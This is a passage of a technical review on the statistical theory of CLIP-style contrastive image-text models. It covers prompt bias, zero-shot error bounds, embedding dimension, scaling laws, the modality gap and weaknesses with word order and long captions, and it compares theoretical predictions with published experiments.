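
They then tested prompt bias on ImageNet photographs that still had their original Flickr captions. For each class, they used the real captions of held-out photographs as prompts and compared them with 18 standard templates, across three sets of 50 classes and three CLIP models. Accuracy with the real captions passed that of the templates at about 10 captions per class and stopped improving at about 100. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, for a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC. YFCC also comes from Flickr, so the captions probably matched the style of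 this model's training data. The theory predicts a benefit from such a match. But choosing captions by class requires labels for the captions, so the comparison measures how much better prompts could be, not what a user without labels can achieve.

In the third experiment, the language model Llama 3 wrote prompts for each class, which requires no labelled captions. On a dataset of textures, these prompts raised top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest scores) by nearly 20 points over the default templates for two of the models. On a dataset of 102 flower species, the single template "a photo of a …, a type of flower" often did better than the generated prompts. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 prompts per class for flowers and aircraft and about 60 for textures. So more prompts help only when they describe the class better than the template does.

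For a kernel method that estimates the density ratio, the theory also includes an error from using only M prompts, which shrinks like 1/M. The error from using n pretraining pairs shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n. The error from the mismatch between prompts and pretraining captions remains however large M is, which is consistent with the plateaus. These rates are for kernel methods, not for CLIP's networks.

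### Guarantees for a nearly optimal CLIP model

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, start from the training loss instead. They assume that each pair has one of K hidden topics and that image and caption are independent given the topic. They also assume that some score between −1 and 1 separates matching from mismatched topics by a margin ν. In the cleanest case, where the separation never fails and scores do not vary within a topic, a model whose loss is within ε of that score's loss satisfies

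top-r zero-shot error ≤ (C + 2)(ε + 2N e^(−ν/τ)) / log(1 + r),

where N is the batch size and C is about K/N for equally common topics, up to logarithms. The prompts are random captions, one for each topic.

The last step of the proof uses the theorem's bound on the average of log Σⱼ exp((sⱼ − s*)/τ), where s* is the score of the right prompt and the sum runs over all K prompts. If the right class is not among the top r, then r or more other prompts score at least as high as s*. The sum is then at least r + 1, so each such mistake adds a term of at least log(1 + r) to the average.

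Chen and colleagues point out that with ν = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, e^(−ν/τ) is only 0.000045. The term 2N e^(−ν/τ) is 0.006 at a batch size of 64, but about 3 at CLIP's batch size of 32,768, where the bound is uninformative. Mehta and Harchaoui also object that the bound grows with the batch size and does not depend explicitly on prompt quality.

The same paper argues that squared error is a poor substitute for the contrastive loss. An image encoder that predicts the caption's embedding by least squares outputs the average caption embedding for the image's topic. A probe can use this output, but a zero-shot prompt also contains incidental details, which can move the prompt's embedding closer to the wrong topic's average. The paper constructs a case with K topics where the zero-shot error is at least 1/(3K) even with unlimited data. For 1,000 topics this lower bound is only 0.03%, so the example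 proves that the error does not vanish, but not that it is large.

The accompanying experiment trains CLIP-style encoders only to bring matching pairs together, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 10%, which is chance level. The encoders can minimize this objective by giving every image and caption the same embedding, so the result shows collapse rather than a weakness of least squares.

The theory also predicts that CLIP's margin stops growing once it is about as large as τ, because the softmax gradient is then tiny. Chen and colleagues added a small reward for high scores on matching pairs and trained pretrained encoders further on three million captioned images. Average zero-shot accuracy on six datasets rose from 39.2% to 41.3%, with gains on five of them, and average linear-probe accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.3%.

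### What the embeddings keep for other tasks

*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Lin and Mei's approximate sufficiency to image-text models. Approximate sufficiency measures how much information an embedding loses about the other half of the pair. With unlimited negatives and no factor of τ in the contrastive loss, the information lost by the image and text embeddings adds up to at most the excess contrastive loss.

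This also applies to systems that write text from a frozen image embedding. For the best such system, the average KL divergence from the true caption distribution equals the information about the caption that the embedding lost. The same holds in reverse for systems that generate images from a text embedding. But sufficiency is relative to the captions. If no caption mentions an animal's breed, the embedding can discard the breed and remain sufficient, and then it can't be used to answer questions about the breed.

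Oko and colleagues also bound zero-shot error by the excess loss. Mehta and Harchaoui note that this result assumes an ideal setting with no prompt bias or residual dependence.

Oko's group then asks why a network of reasonable size could compute the optimal score. They model the data as two trees with a shared root. The root holds the high-level content, each branch adds detail, and the leaves are the parts of the image or the words of the caption. The image and caption are independent given the root, so the density ratio depends on them only through the root's distribution given the image and its distribution given the caption.

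Belief propagation computes these probabilities by passing evidence from the leaves to the root. Suppose the root is "dog" or "cat" and each of three image patches looks like the right animal with probability 0.8. If two patches look like a dog and one looks like a cat, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 for "dog" and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for "cat". The odds are 4 to 1, so the probability of "dog" is 0.8 if both animals are equally common. In a deeper tree, belief propagation repeats this calculation at every level.

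Oko and colleagues prove that transformers can approximate the procedure efficiently, avoiding the exponential complexity of approximating an arbitrary function of a large image. In simulations on data from the tree model, trained transformers came close to the optimum, and on data unlike their training data they behaved much like belief propagation. Real photographs and captions may not follow such a tree, so the result explains how efficient encoders could exist, but its direct support comes only from simulated data.

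### How many dimensions the embeddings need

*Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues) connects gradient training on CLIP-type losses to the singular value decomposition of a cross-covariance matrix when each encoder is a single matrix. The embedding dimension k then limits how many singular directions the model keeps. For nonlinear encoders, two recent results seem to conflict.

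Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, find that extra dimensions are often unnecessary. In one experiment, two 20-dimensional inputs share five numbers and are otherwise independent. Matching accuracy and the estimated dimension of the embeddings both level off once the embedding dimension k exceeds five, and the learned temperature falls towards zero. They also trained on measurements of RNA and surface proteins from the same bone marrow cells. Accuracy levelled off at about ten dimensions, although the RNA inputs had 200 dimensions and the protein inputs had 24.

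Their theorem states that if perfectly aligned embeddings exist, minimisers of InfoNCE with a learned temperature have exactly the intrinsic dimension of the shared information. However, their definition of intrinsic dimension allows any measurable one-to-one function between embeddings. Such a function can combine two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so under the literal definition every non-constant embedding has intrinsic dimension 1. Requiring the function to be continuous would fix this. The experiments do not depend on the definition.

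Stuart and Wolf prove a limit in the other direction. Their theorem that two encoders can approximate any joint distribution lets k grow, and they construct a case where a small k fails. Each item is a single number between −1 and 1, and the PMI of a pair is, up to a constant,

cos(π(x − x')) + cos(2π(x − x')).

Unit-length embeddings in four dimensions represent this score exactly when τ = ½. With three or fewer dimensions, the KL divergence from the true distribution stays above a fixed positive number for every encoder and temperature.

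The two results are compatible. In the four-dimensional solution, the embeddings lie on a closed curve, so a single number still locates each item, but it takes four dimensions to give the right scores. In the synthetic data of Gui and colleagues, the two items share their common numbers without noise, so the model only has to identify the exact match, which it can do with few dimensions at a very low temperature. Captions match images much less exactly, so the number of dimensions CLIP needs depends on the shape of the PMI as well as the number of underlying factors they share.

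With three or more kinds of data, adding embedding dimensions may not help. Suppose an image, a caption and a sound each carry a random sign, and the sound's sign is the product of the other two. Every pair is independent, so every pairwise density ratio is 1 and there is nothing to learn from pairs, although any two of the signs determine the third. Stuart and Wolf prove that the common practice of adding the pairwise scores can match every pairwise relation but not every joint distribution. Their alternative multiplies the three embeddings entry by entry and sums the products with learned weights. With enough dimensions, this score can approximate any joint distribution, and a search system can still compute its stored embeddings in advance.

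## Where has the theory matched large image-text experiments, and where has it not?

The agreement between the theory and large image-text experiments is mostly qualitative. Extra negatives help up to a point, error falls smoothly with compute, and two losses with the same ideal score perform about equally well. None of these experiments measures the singular values that the theory's quantitative predictions depend on, so those predictions remain untested. The known weaknesses of CLIP models don't contradict any theorem, but several involve a violated assumption or a question the theorems don't settle.

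### Negatives

Li and colleagues tested their bounds by training CLIP models on n = 6, 10 and 14 million pairs from DFN, a filtered collection of web images with captions. For each n, they drew a fixed pool of m pairs, with m set to 1%, 10%, 40%, 70% or 100% of n. The pool's captions served as negatives for every image, and its images as negatives for every caption. Every run processed 320 million samples. They measured top-1 zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval on MSCOCO and Flickr, two sets of captioned photographs. They scored retrieval by the share of queries for which the right item ranked first.

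| Pairs n | √n | Smallest pool m | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 2,449 | 60,000 | 53 |
| 10 million | 3,162 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 14 million | 3,742 | 140,000 | 23 |

Performance rose with m and then levelled off when m was between √n and n, closer to n. The bounds give a turning point of √n for separate negatives and n for shared negatives.

The smallest pool is 24 to 37 times larger than √n, so the experiment could not have located a turning point at √n. But a turning point there would have produced a flat curve, so the rise is evidence against it. The evidence that the turning point grows in proportion to n is weaker, because the largest n is only 2.3 times the smallest and neighbouring pool sizes differ by factors of 1.4 to 10.

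Li and colleagues take the turning point below n as a sign that real training depends on m more favourably than their 1/√m bound implies. Their runs also violate the bound's assumption that the negatives are independent of the positive pairs. The runs with fewer pairs repeat each pair more often, so the runs differ in more than n.

Li and colleagues limited the total number of different negatives, whereas ordinary CLIP training draws new negatives from the whole dataset for every batch, so over many batches an image is compared with far more captions than one batch holds. Their experiment therefore does not show how large a training batch should be. Their theorem also bounds the chance that the partner outranks one random negative, while the retrieval test requires the partner to outrank every other item. The theory predicted the direction correctly, unlike the older bounds that worsen with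 m, but it predicted the turning point only roughly.

### A scaling law derived from a spectrum

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws*, derive one from an assumed spectrum. In their model, each member of a positive pair is a shared signal plus its own noise, and all of these are Gaussian. The learner sees only k directions of the data. Its score is bilinear, which means a weighted sum of products of one coordinate of x and one coordinate of x'. With Gaussian negatives, the average of exp(s/τ) has an exact formula. After the weights absorb the temperature, InfoNCE becomes

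−E[s(x,x⁺)] + ½ E[s(x,x⁻)²].

This is half the spectral loss. The second-order approximation that links the two losses is therefore exact in this model.

Chen and colleagues assume that the signal's variance in direction i falls like i^(−a) and the noise's like i^(−b), with b > 1. The correlation between partners in direction i then falls like i^(−δ), where δ = a − b. These correlations are the eigenvalues of T for linear functions. Keeping only k directions raises the lowest achievable loss by half the sum of the discarded squared eigenvalues, which shrinks like k^(1−2δ). Stopping training early and having only n training pairs each add a further error. The error from finite data grows with the number of pairs of directions the model has learned, because a bilinear score has a separate weight for each pair.

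The best use of a compute budget C balances these errors. Chen and colleagues approximate C as steps × n × k². For b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the formulas give an optimal number of steps that grows like C^(1/3), with n growing like C^(4/9) and k like C^(1/9), while the excess loss falls like C^(−1/9). With 1,000 times as much compute, it is best to use 10 times as many steps, 22 times as many pairs and roughly double the k, which cuts the excess loss by about half.

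On synthetic Gaussian data, the approximation error fell with k at a slope of −2.01, against a predicted −2.00. The error from unfinished training fell at a slope of −0.86, against a predicted −0.91. The data were generated with the spectra the theory assumes, so these tests check the algebra but not the assumption. Chen and colleagues describe the model as idealised, not as a quantitative account of CLIP.

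### Measured scaling laws

Cherti and colleagues published the first reproducible scaling laws for CLIP in 2023, using training runs of 3, 12.8 and 34 billion samples from LAION, an open web dataset. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues report the newest detailed measurements in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025). They point out that the longest of the earlier runs repeated each image-text pair about 17 times. Heavy repetition lowers accuracy and distorts extrapolation.

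Nezhurina and colleagues trained 15 sizes of CLIP model at 11 lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples, and kept repetition below three passes. They took the lowest error at each compute level and fitted

error = A (C + B)^(−p) + E,

where B matters only at small compute and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. For models trained on DataComp, an open set of 1.4 billion pairs, the fits gave these values. The retrieval error is the share of MSCOCO queries for which the right image is missing from the top five.

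| Learning-rate schedule | Task | Exponent p | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.227 | 0.111 |
| cosine | MSCOCO retrieval | 0.230 | 0.216 |
| constant | ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.168 | 0.121 |
| constant | MSCOCO retrieval | 0.123 | 0.089 |

At p = 0.227, using ten times as much compute removes 41% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes 21 times as much compute.

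Nezhurina and colleagues fitted the curve to the smaller runs, and it predicted the larger ones well. For a ViT-L/14 trained on 3.07 billion samples, it predicted 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and the measured value was 76.6%. For the larger ViT-H/14, it predicted 77.9%, and the measured value was 78.4%. A formula without the floor predicted 80.5% for the same model, which is clearly too high. At 12.8 billion samples, the full formula gave 79.6% for the ViT-L/14. The DataComp paper had reported 79.2%, from a run that repeated the data about nine times.

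### Does the spectrum predict the curve?

Nobody has measured the singular-value decay of image-text data and then used it to predict a CLIP curve. The bilinear model assumes a power law, and its two exponents, b and δ, are free. For every b above 1, some δ gives exactly the measured exponent of 0.227 (for example, b = 2 with δ = 1.75, or b = 1.2 with δ = 1.44), so matching that exponent does not test the model.

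The two exponents also describe different quantities, since the model's is for excess contrastive loss and the measured one is for ImageNet error. The measured exponent depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as the data, and it moved from 0.227 to 0.168 when the schedule changed. Part of that change may come from the fit, because a lower fitted floor can compensate for a smaller exponent. For this reason, Nezhurina and colleagues warn that exponents alone do not show which model scales better.

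In both balanced regimes of the bilinear model, the number of processed samples (steps × n) must grow faster than C^(5/7), an exponent of about 0.71, whatever the values of the free exponents. For CLIP, Nezhurina and colleagues estimate that the best number of samples rises from 23.0 to 26.4 billion as compute rises from 2.14 to 2.59 trillion GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations), which implies an exponent of about 0.72. This agreement is weak support for the model, because rounding in the published figures could put the exponent on either side of 0.71. The model also assumes k² operations per sample, which only crudely approximates the compute a transformer uses.

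The 11.1% error floor fits the theory of zero-shot prediction better than it fits the bilinear model. In Mehta and Harchaoui's analysis, prompt bias and residual dependence do not shrink with more training pairs, so both would add to a floor. No experiment has measured how much of the 11.1% comes from each of these, from errors in the ImageNet labels, or from limits of the method.

Comparisons between datasets also agree qualitatively with the theory. Training on DataComp scaled better than training on Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION, for ImageNet classification, but no better for MSCOCO retrieval. OpenAI's original CLIP dataset scaled better than LAION for classification and worse for retrieval. In the theory, the dataset determines the singular functions, and how much of the labels these functions capture depends on the task, so the best dataset can differ between tasks. However, DFN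 was the best for both tasks in runs of up to 300 million samples.

### Other losses on image-text data

SigLIP replaces the softmax with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, as word2vec does for word pairs. Like InfoNCE, this loss trains the model's scores to approximate PMI, so the theory does not predict a large difference between the two losses. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained SigLIP and CLIP on DataComp, SigLIP scaled about as well as CLIP or slightly worse. They conclude that earlier reports of an advantage for SigLIP did not control for the training data.

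The spectral loss instead targets the density ratio itself, so it would be a better test of the theory. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced SigLIP, notes that the vast majority of contrastive image-text work uses softmax InfoNCE. No published image-text model at the scale of DataComp, or even of the 12 million pairs in CC12M, appears to use the spectral or chi-squared loss. The exact eigenspace result has therefore not been tested directly on this kind of data, and the evidence for the spectral loss comes from image benchmarks on CIFAR and ImageNet.

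Adding a captioning loss did change the curve. MaMMUT, which trains on both the contrastive loss and a captioning loss, did worse than CLIP at small scale but overtook it between 10 and 100 billion GFLOPs. Its fitted floor on ImageNet was 7.6%, against CLIP's 11.1%. Training on captioning alone did worse than CLIP. An embedding that reached the unrestricted minimum of the contrastive loss would already keep everything in the image that predicts the caption, so captioning could add no information to it. The gain suggests that real models are well short of that minimum, whether because of limited k, data or training.

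### Embedding dimension and measured spectra

The number of dimensions k determines which features a spectral embedding keeps, but there appears to be no controlled comparison of different k in large image-text models. Released CLIP models with different k also have different networks, so differences in their accuracy cannot be attributed to k. *A-TPT* (2025) lists k = 1,024 for the ResNet-50, 512 for the larger ResNet-101 and the two ViT-B models, and 768 for the ViT-L/14.

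*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix to identify which of a trained model's k dimensions are noise. Removing the directions it classes as noise left zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet unchanged. Removing the same number of random directions generally reduced accuracy, which fell sharply for CLIP ViT-L/14 but rose slightly for SigLIP2 ViT-L/16. This is consistent with a limited number of leading features carrying the class information. But any embedding with unused directions would give the same result, whether or not the remaining directions are singular functions.

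A covariance spectrum also differs from the spectrum in the theory. A minimiser of the two-encoder spectral loss can scale one encoder up and the other down along any direction, so its image embeddings alone can have almost any spectrum. For such a minimiser, the product of the second-moment matrices of the image and text embeddings would have the σᵢ² as its eigenvalues. CLIP's embeddings come from another loss and have unit length, so even that product would not give the singular values of its training data.

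*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) studies models trained on CC12M and also reports their effective dimensions using RankMe, which rescales the singular values of an embedding matrix to sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy. Ten equal singular values give a RankMe of 10. The finding in the title does not contradict the theorems, because although a larger encoder has no higher approximation error, its estimation error can grow and training may find a different solution. The bounds do not give the encoder size at which performance starts to fall.

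### The gap between image and text embeddings

In trained CLIP models, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the unit sphere, a pattern called the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which can be at most 2, using reconstructed embeddings of ImageNet data.

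| Model | Distance between averages |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.859 |
| CLIP-L | 0.864 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.769 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.837 |
| SigLIP | 1.130 |
| SigLIP2 | 1.128 |

Image and caption embeddings can stay in separate groups without raising the InfoNCE loss, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. For example, we can add one coordinate to unit-length embeddings, equal to c for every image and −c for every caption, and multiply the other coordinates by √(1−c²) to keep the length at one. Every score s becomes (1−c²)s − c², and multiplying the temperature by 1−c² then gives exactly the same loss as before. With c = 0.4, the average image and average caption embeddings are at least 0.8 apart, and the change requires only one extra dimension and a temperature 16% lower.

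Such a coordinate can arise from the PMI operator. In the dog and cat example with two captions, the constant part of PMI is negative, so the two encoders must give it opposite signs, which is a modality gap. InfoNCE allows this feature but does not require it, because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The spectral loss rules out the opposite signs because, at its minimum, scores over independent pairs average 1, as the density ratio does, so the average image and text embeddings have an inner product of 1. The two averages can still differ in length.

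Researchers disagree about what causes the gap in practice. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several explanations. One group found that untrained encoders already place images and text in separate narrow cones, and that training does not close the distance. Another found that neither initialisation nor differences between the data types explains the gap, and that it does not arise when InfoNCE training uses few dimensions. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) argues that the part of the loss that pushes negatives away drives images and text towards opposite sides of the sphere. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) attributes the gap to the loss and the initialisation together. The invariance above favours explanations that involve initialisation, since a loss that is unaffected by a gap will not remove one that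 is there at the start. The invariance does not explain why training would create a gap.

Reducing the modality gap has mixed effects on downstream performance. A regulariser in one of the reviewed studies reduced the gap and improved zero-shot accuracy, but *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* found that shifting the text embeddings had inconsistent effects on downstream results. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that a smaller gap does not always improve zero-shot performance, and examines whether the corrected models concentrate their predictions on a few classes.

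Part of the inconsistency follows from how scores are computed. Adding the same vector to every text embedding changes all of an image's class scores by the same amount, so the zero-shot prediction stays the same. When a caption is used to search a collection of images, each image's score changes by a different amount, so the ranking can change. Rescaling the shifted embeddings to unit length can change both the prediction and the ranking. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) similarly argues that the outcome depends jointly on the intervention and on how the downstream task uses the embeddings. The theorems describe scores between images and captions but leave open where each group of embeddings sits, so they don't cover the modality gap.

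### Unit length and the learned temperature

CLIP breaks some of the theory's assumptions. Its embeddings have length one, so they can't produce the spectral loss's ideal scores. Its temperature at the end of training, which *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives as 0.01, is too low to treat InfoNCE as a spectral loss.

InfoNCE itself can work with unit-length embeddings, because at τ = 0.01 the model's density ratios can span a factor of e²⁰⁰, more than any dataset needs. CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 is the lowest its cap allows, and the theory suggests a likely reason. In a training set of 400 million pairs where every image and caption appears once, each true pair has a PMI of log(400 million) ≈ 20, and all other pairs have a PMI of minus infinity. Fitting these targets with bounded scores pushes the temperature toward zero. If so, the final temperature reflects the designers' choice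 of cap, not a property of the population of images and captions.

### Word order

CLIP models are often insensitive to word order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) attributes this partly to the training signal, citing evidence that text with no word order can be enough to train strong zero-shot image models. Training does little to teach a model how words combine if the model can lower the loss without learning this.

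The spectral theory can quantify that incentive. Suppose 1% of the pairs show a dog and a cat in a chase, each animal is the chaser half the time, and the caption names the right chaser in 90% of cases. The feature "who chases whom", defined on this 1%, has a singular value of 0.8 in the co-occurrence operator, however rare such pictures are. In the PMI operator its singular value is only 0.011, because there it shrinks in proportion to the share of such pairs in the data. Learning the feature lowers the InfoNCE loss (without the factor of τ) by 0.0037.

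With limited k, a model trained with InfoNCE would therefore drop this feature and keep distinctions among common images, so the weakness matches the theory for InfoNCE. The spectral loss would rank the feature much higher, but it would also rank every other rare and reliable distinction higher, and there may be far more than k of these.

### Long captions

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud et al., 2026) found a related weakness in how models read long captions. It tested CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2 on DOCCI, a set of 5,000 images whose captions average 142 tokens (words or pieces of words) and usually open with a sentence that sums up the picture. The paper kept only the first two sentences of each caption, which fit within the original CLIP's 77-token limit. Retrieval fell for all four models when copies of "This is a photo." were placed before those sentences. Swapping the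 two sentences also hurt every model, and SigLIP2 lost the most, 8.5%.

Fine-tuning on long captions did not fix this. Long-CLIP extends CLIP's text limit to 248 tokens and trains on 1.2 million images with long captions. Its text-to-image retrieval on DOCCI fell by 9.7% when the researchers swapped the first and fourth sentences of the captions, and by 17.1% when they deleted the first. They attribute the drops to a shortcut, since the opening sentence contains much of the information and the model can match images to captions without using the rest.

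The DeBias-CLIP experiments tested the explanation by changing the captions. Long-CLIP trains on the full caption and a short one made of its opening sentence, while DeBias-CLIP builds the short caption from the other sentences. The table shows how often the right image ranked first, in per cent, as each change was added to the ones before.

| Training | DOCCI (long) | Urban1k (long) | COCO (short) |
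|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 71.4 | 79.5 | 40.4 |
| three epochs | 75.2 | 82.7 | 40.6 |
| short caption without the opening sentence | 80.9 | 92.6 | 42.2 |
| random choice of the other sentences | 80.8 | 92.5 | 41.9 |
| blank tokens before the short caption | 79.7 | 93.0 | 43.0 |

Most of the gain on long captions comes from dropping the opening sentence, which supports the shortcut explanation. The performance loss from swapping the first and fourth sentences shrank from 9.7% to 3.5% for models that started from CLIP. It was still 6.1% for SigLIP and 6.5% for SigLIP2, so some of the sensitivity to sentence order comes from the original training.

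The theory treats a caption as a single item, without regard to the position of text within it. At the minimum of InfoNCE, a longer caption should retrieve at least as well as its first sentence, because extra text cannot reduce the information about the image. These encoders retrieve worse with the full caption, so they are far from that minimum on long captions. One reason is batch size. Lavoie and colleagues trained with batches of 256 pairs, where the loss starts near log 256 = 5.5 and cannot fall below zero. Once the opening sentence singles out the right image among 256, the remaining sentences can lower the loss very little. The ideal score is the same for every batch size, but the penalty for ignoring details is much smaller in a small batch.

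The tests that move or pad sentences also break an assumption, because captions such as "This is a photo. This is a photo. …" hardly ever occur in training, so the density ratio that the model should reproduce has no meaningful value for them. The zero-shot guarantees likewise assume that new images would receive captions with the same probabilities as in pretraining.

### Quantities without measurements

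The guarantees for image-text models depend on the labelling error α, singular values such as σₖ₊₁, and the gaps between those values. Guarantees for a single type of data can use the partition measure ρ instead. No published work appears to report any of these quantities for a web-scale dataset. Zhang, Wang and Wang's figures for CLIP are measurements of trained encoders, not of the training pairs.

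Counting training pairs does not give the population singular values needed to compute the probe bound. If every image and caption in the training set is different, all singular values of the normalized table of pair counts equal 1, as in an augmentation graph built from a dataset, and the bound is infinite. The population's singular values may be much smaller, because many captions could have accompanied each image. Estimating them requires a model that judges which unseen pairs are plausible, so the estimate depends on that model. For this reason, no CLIP experiment has confirmed or contradicted the numerical value of a spectral guarantee.
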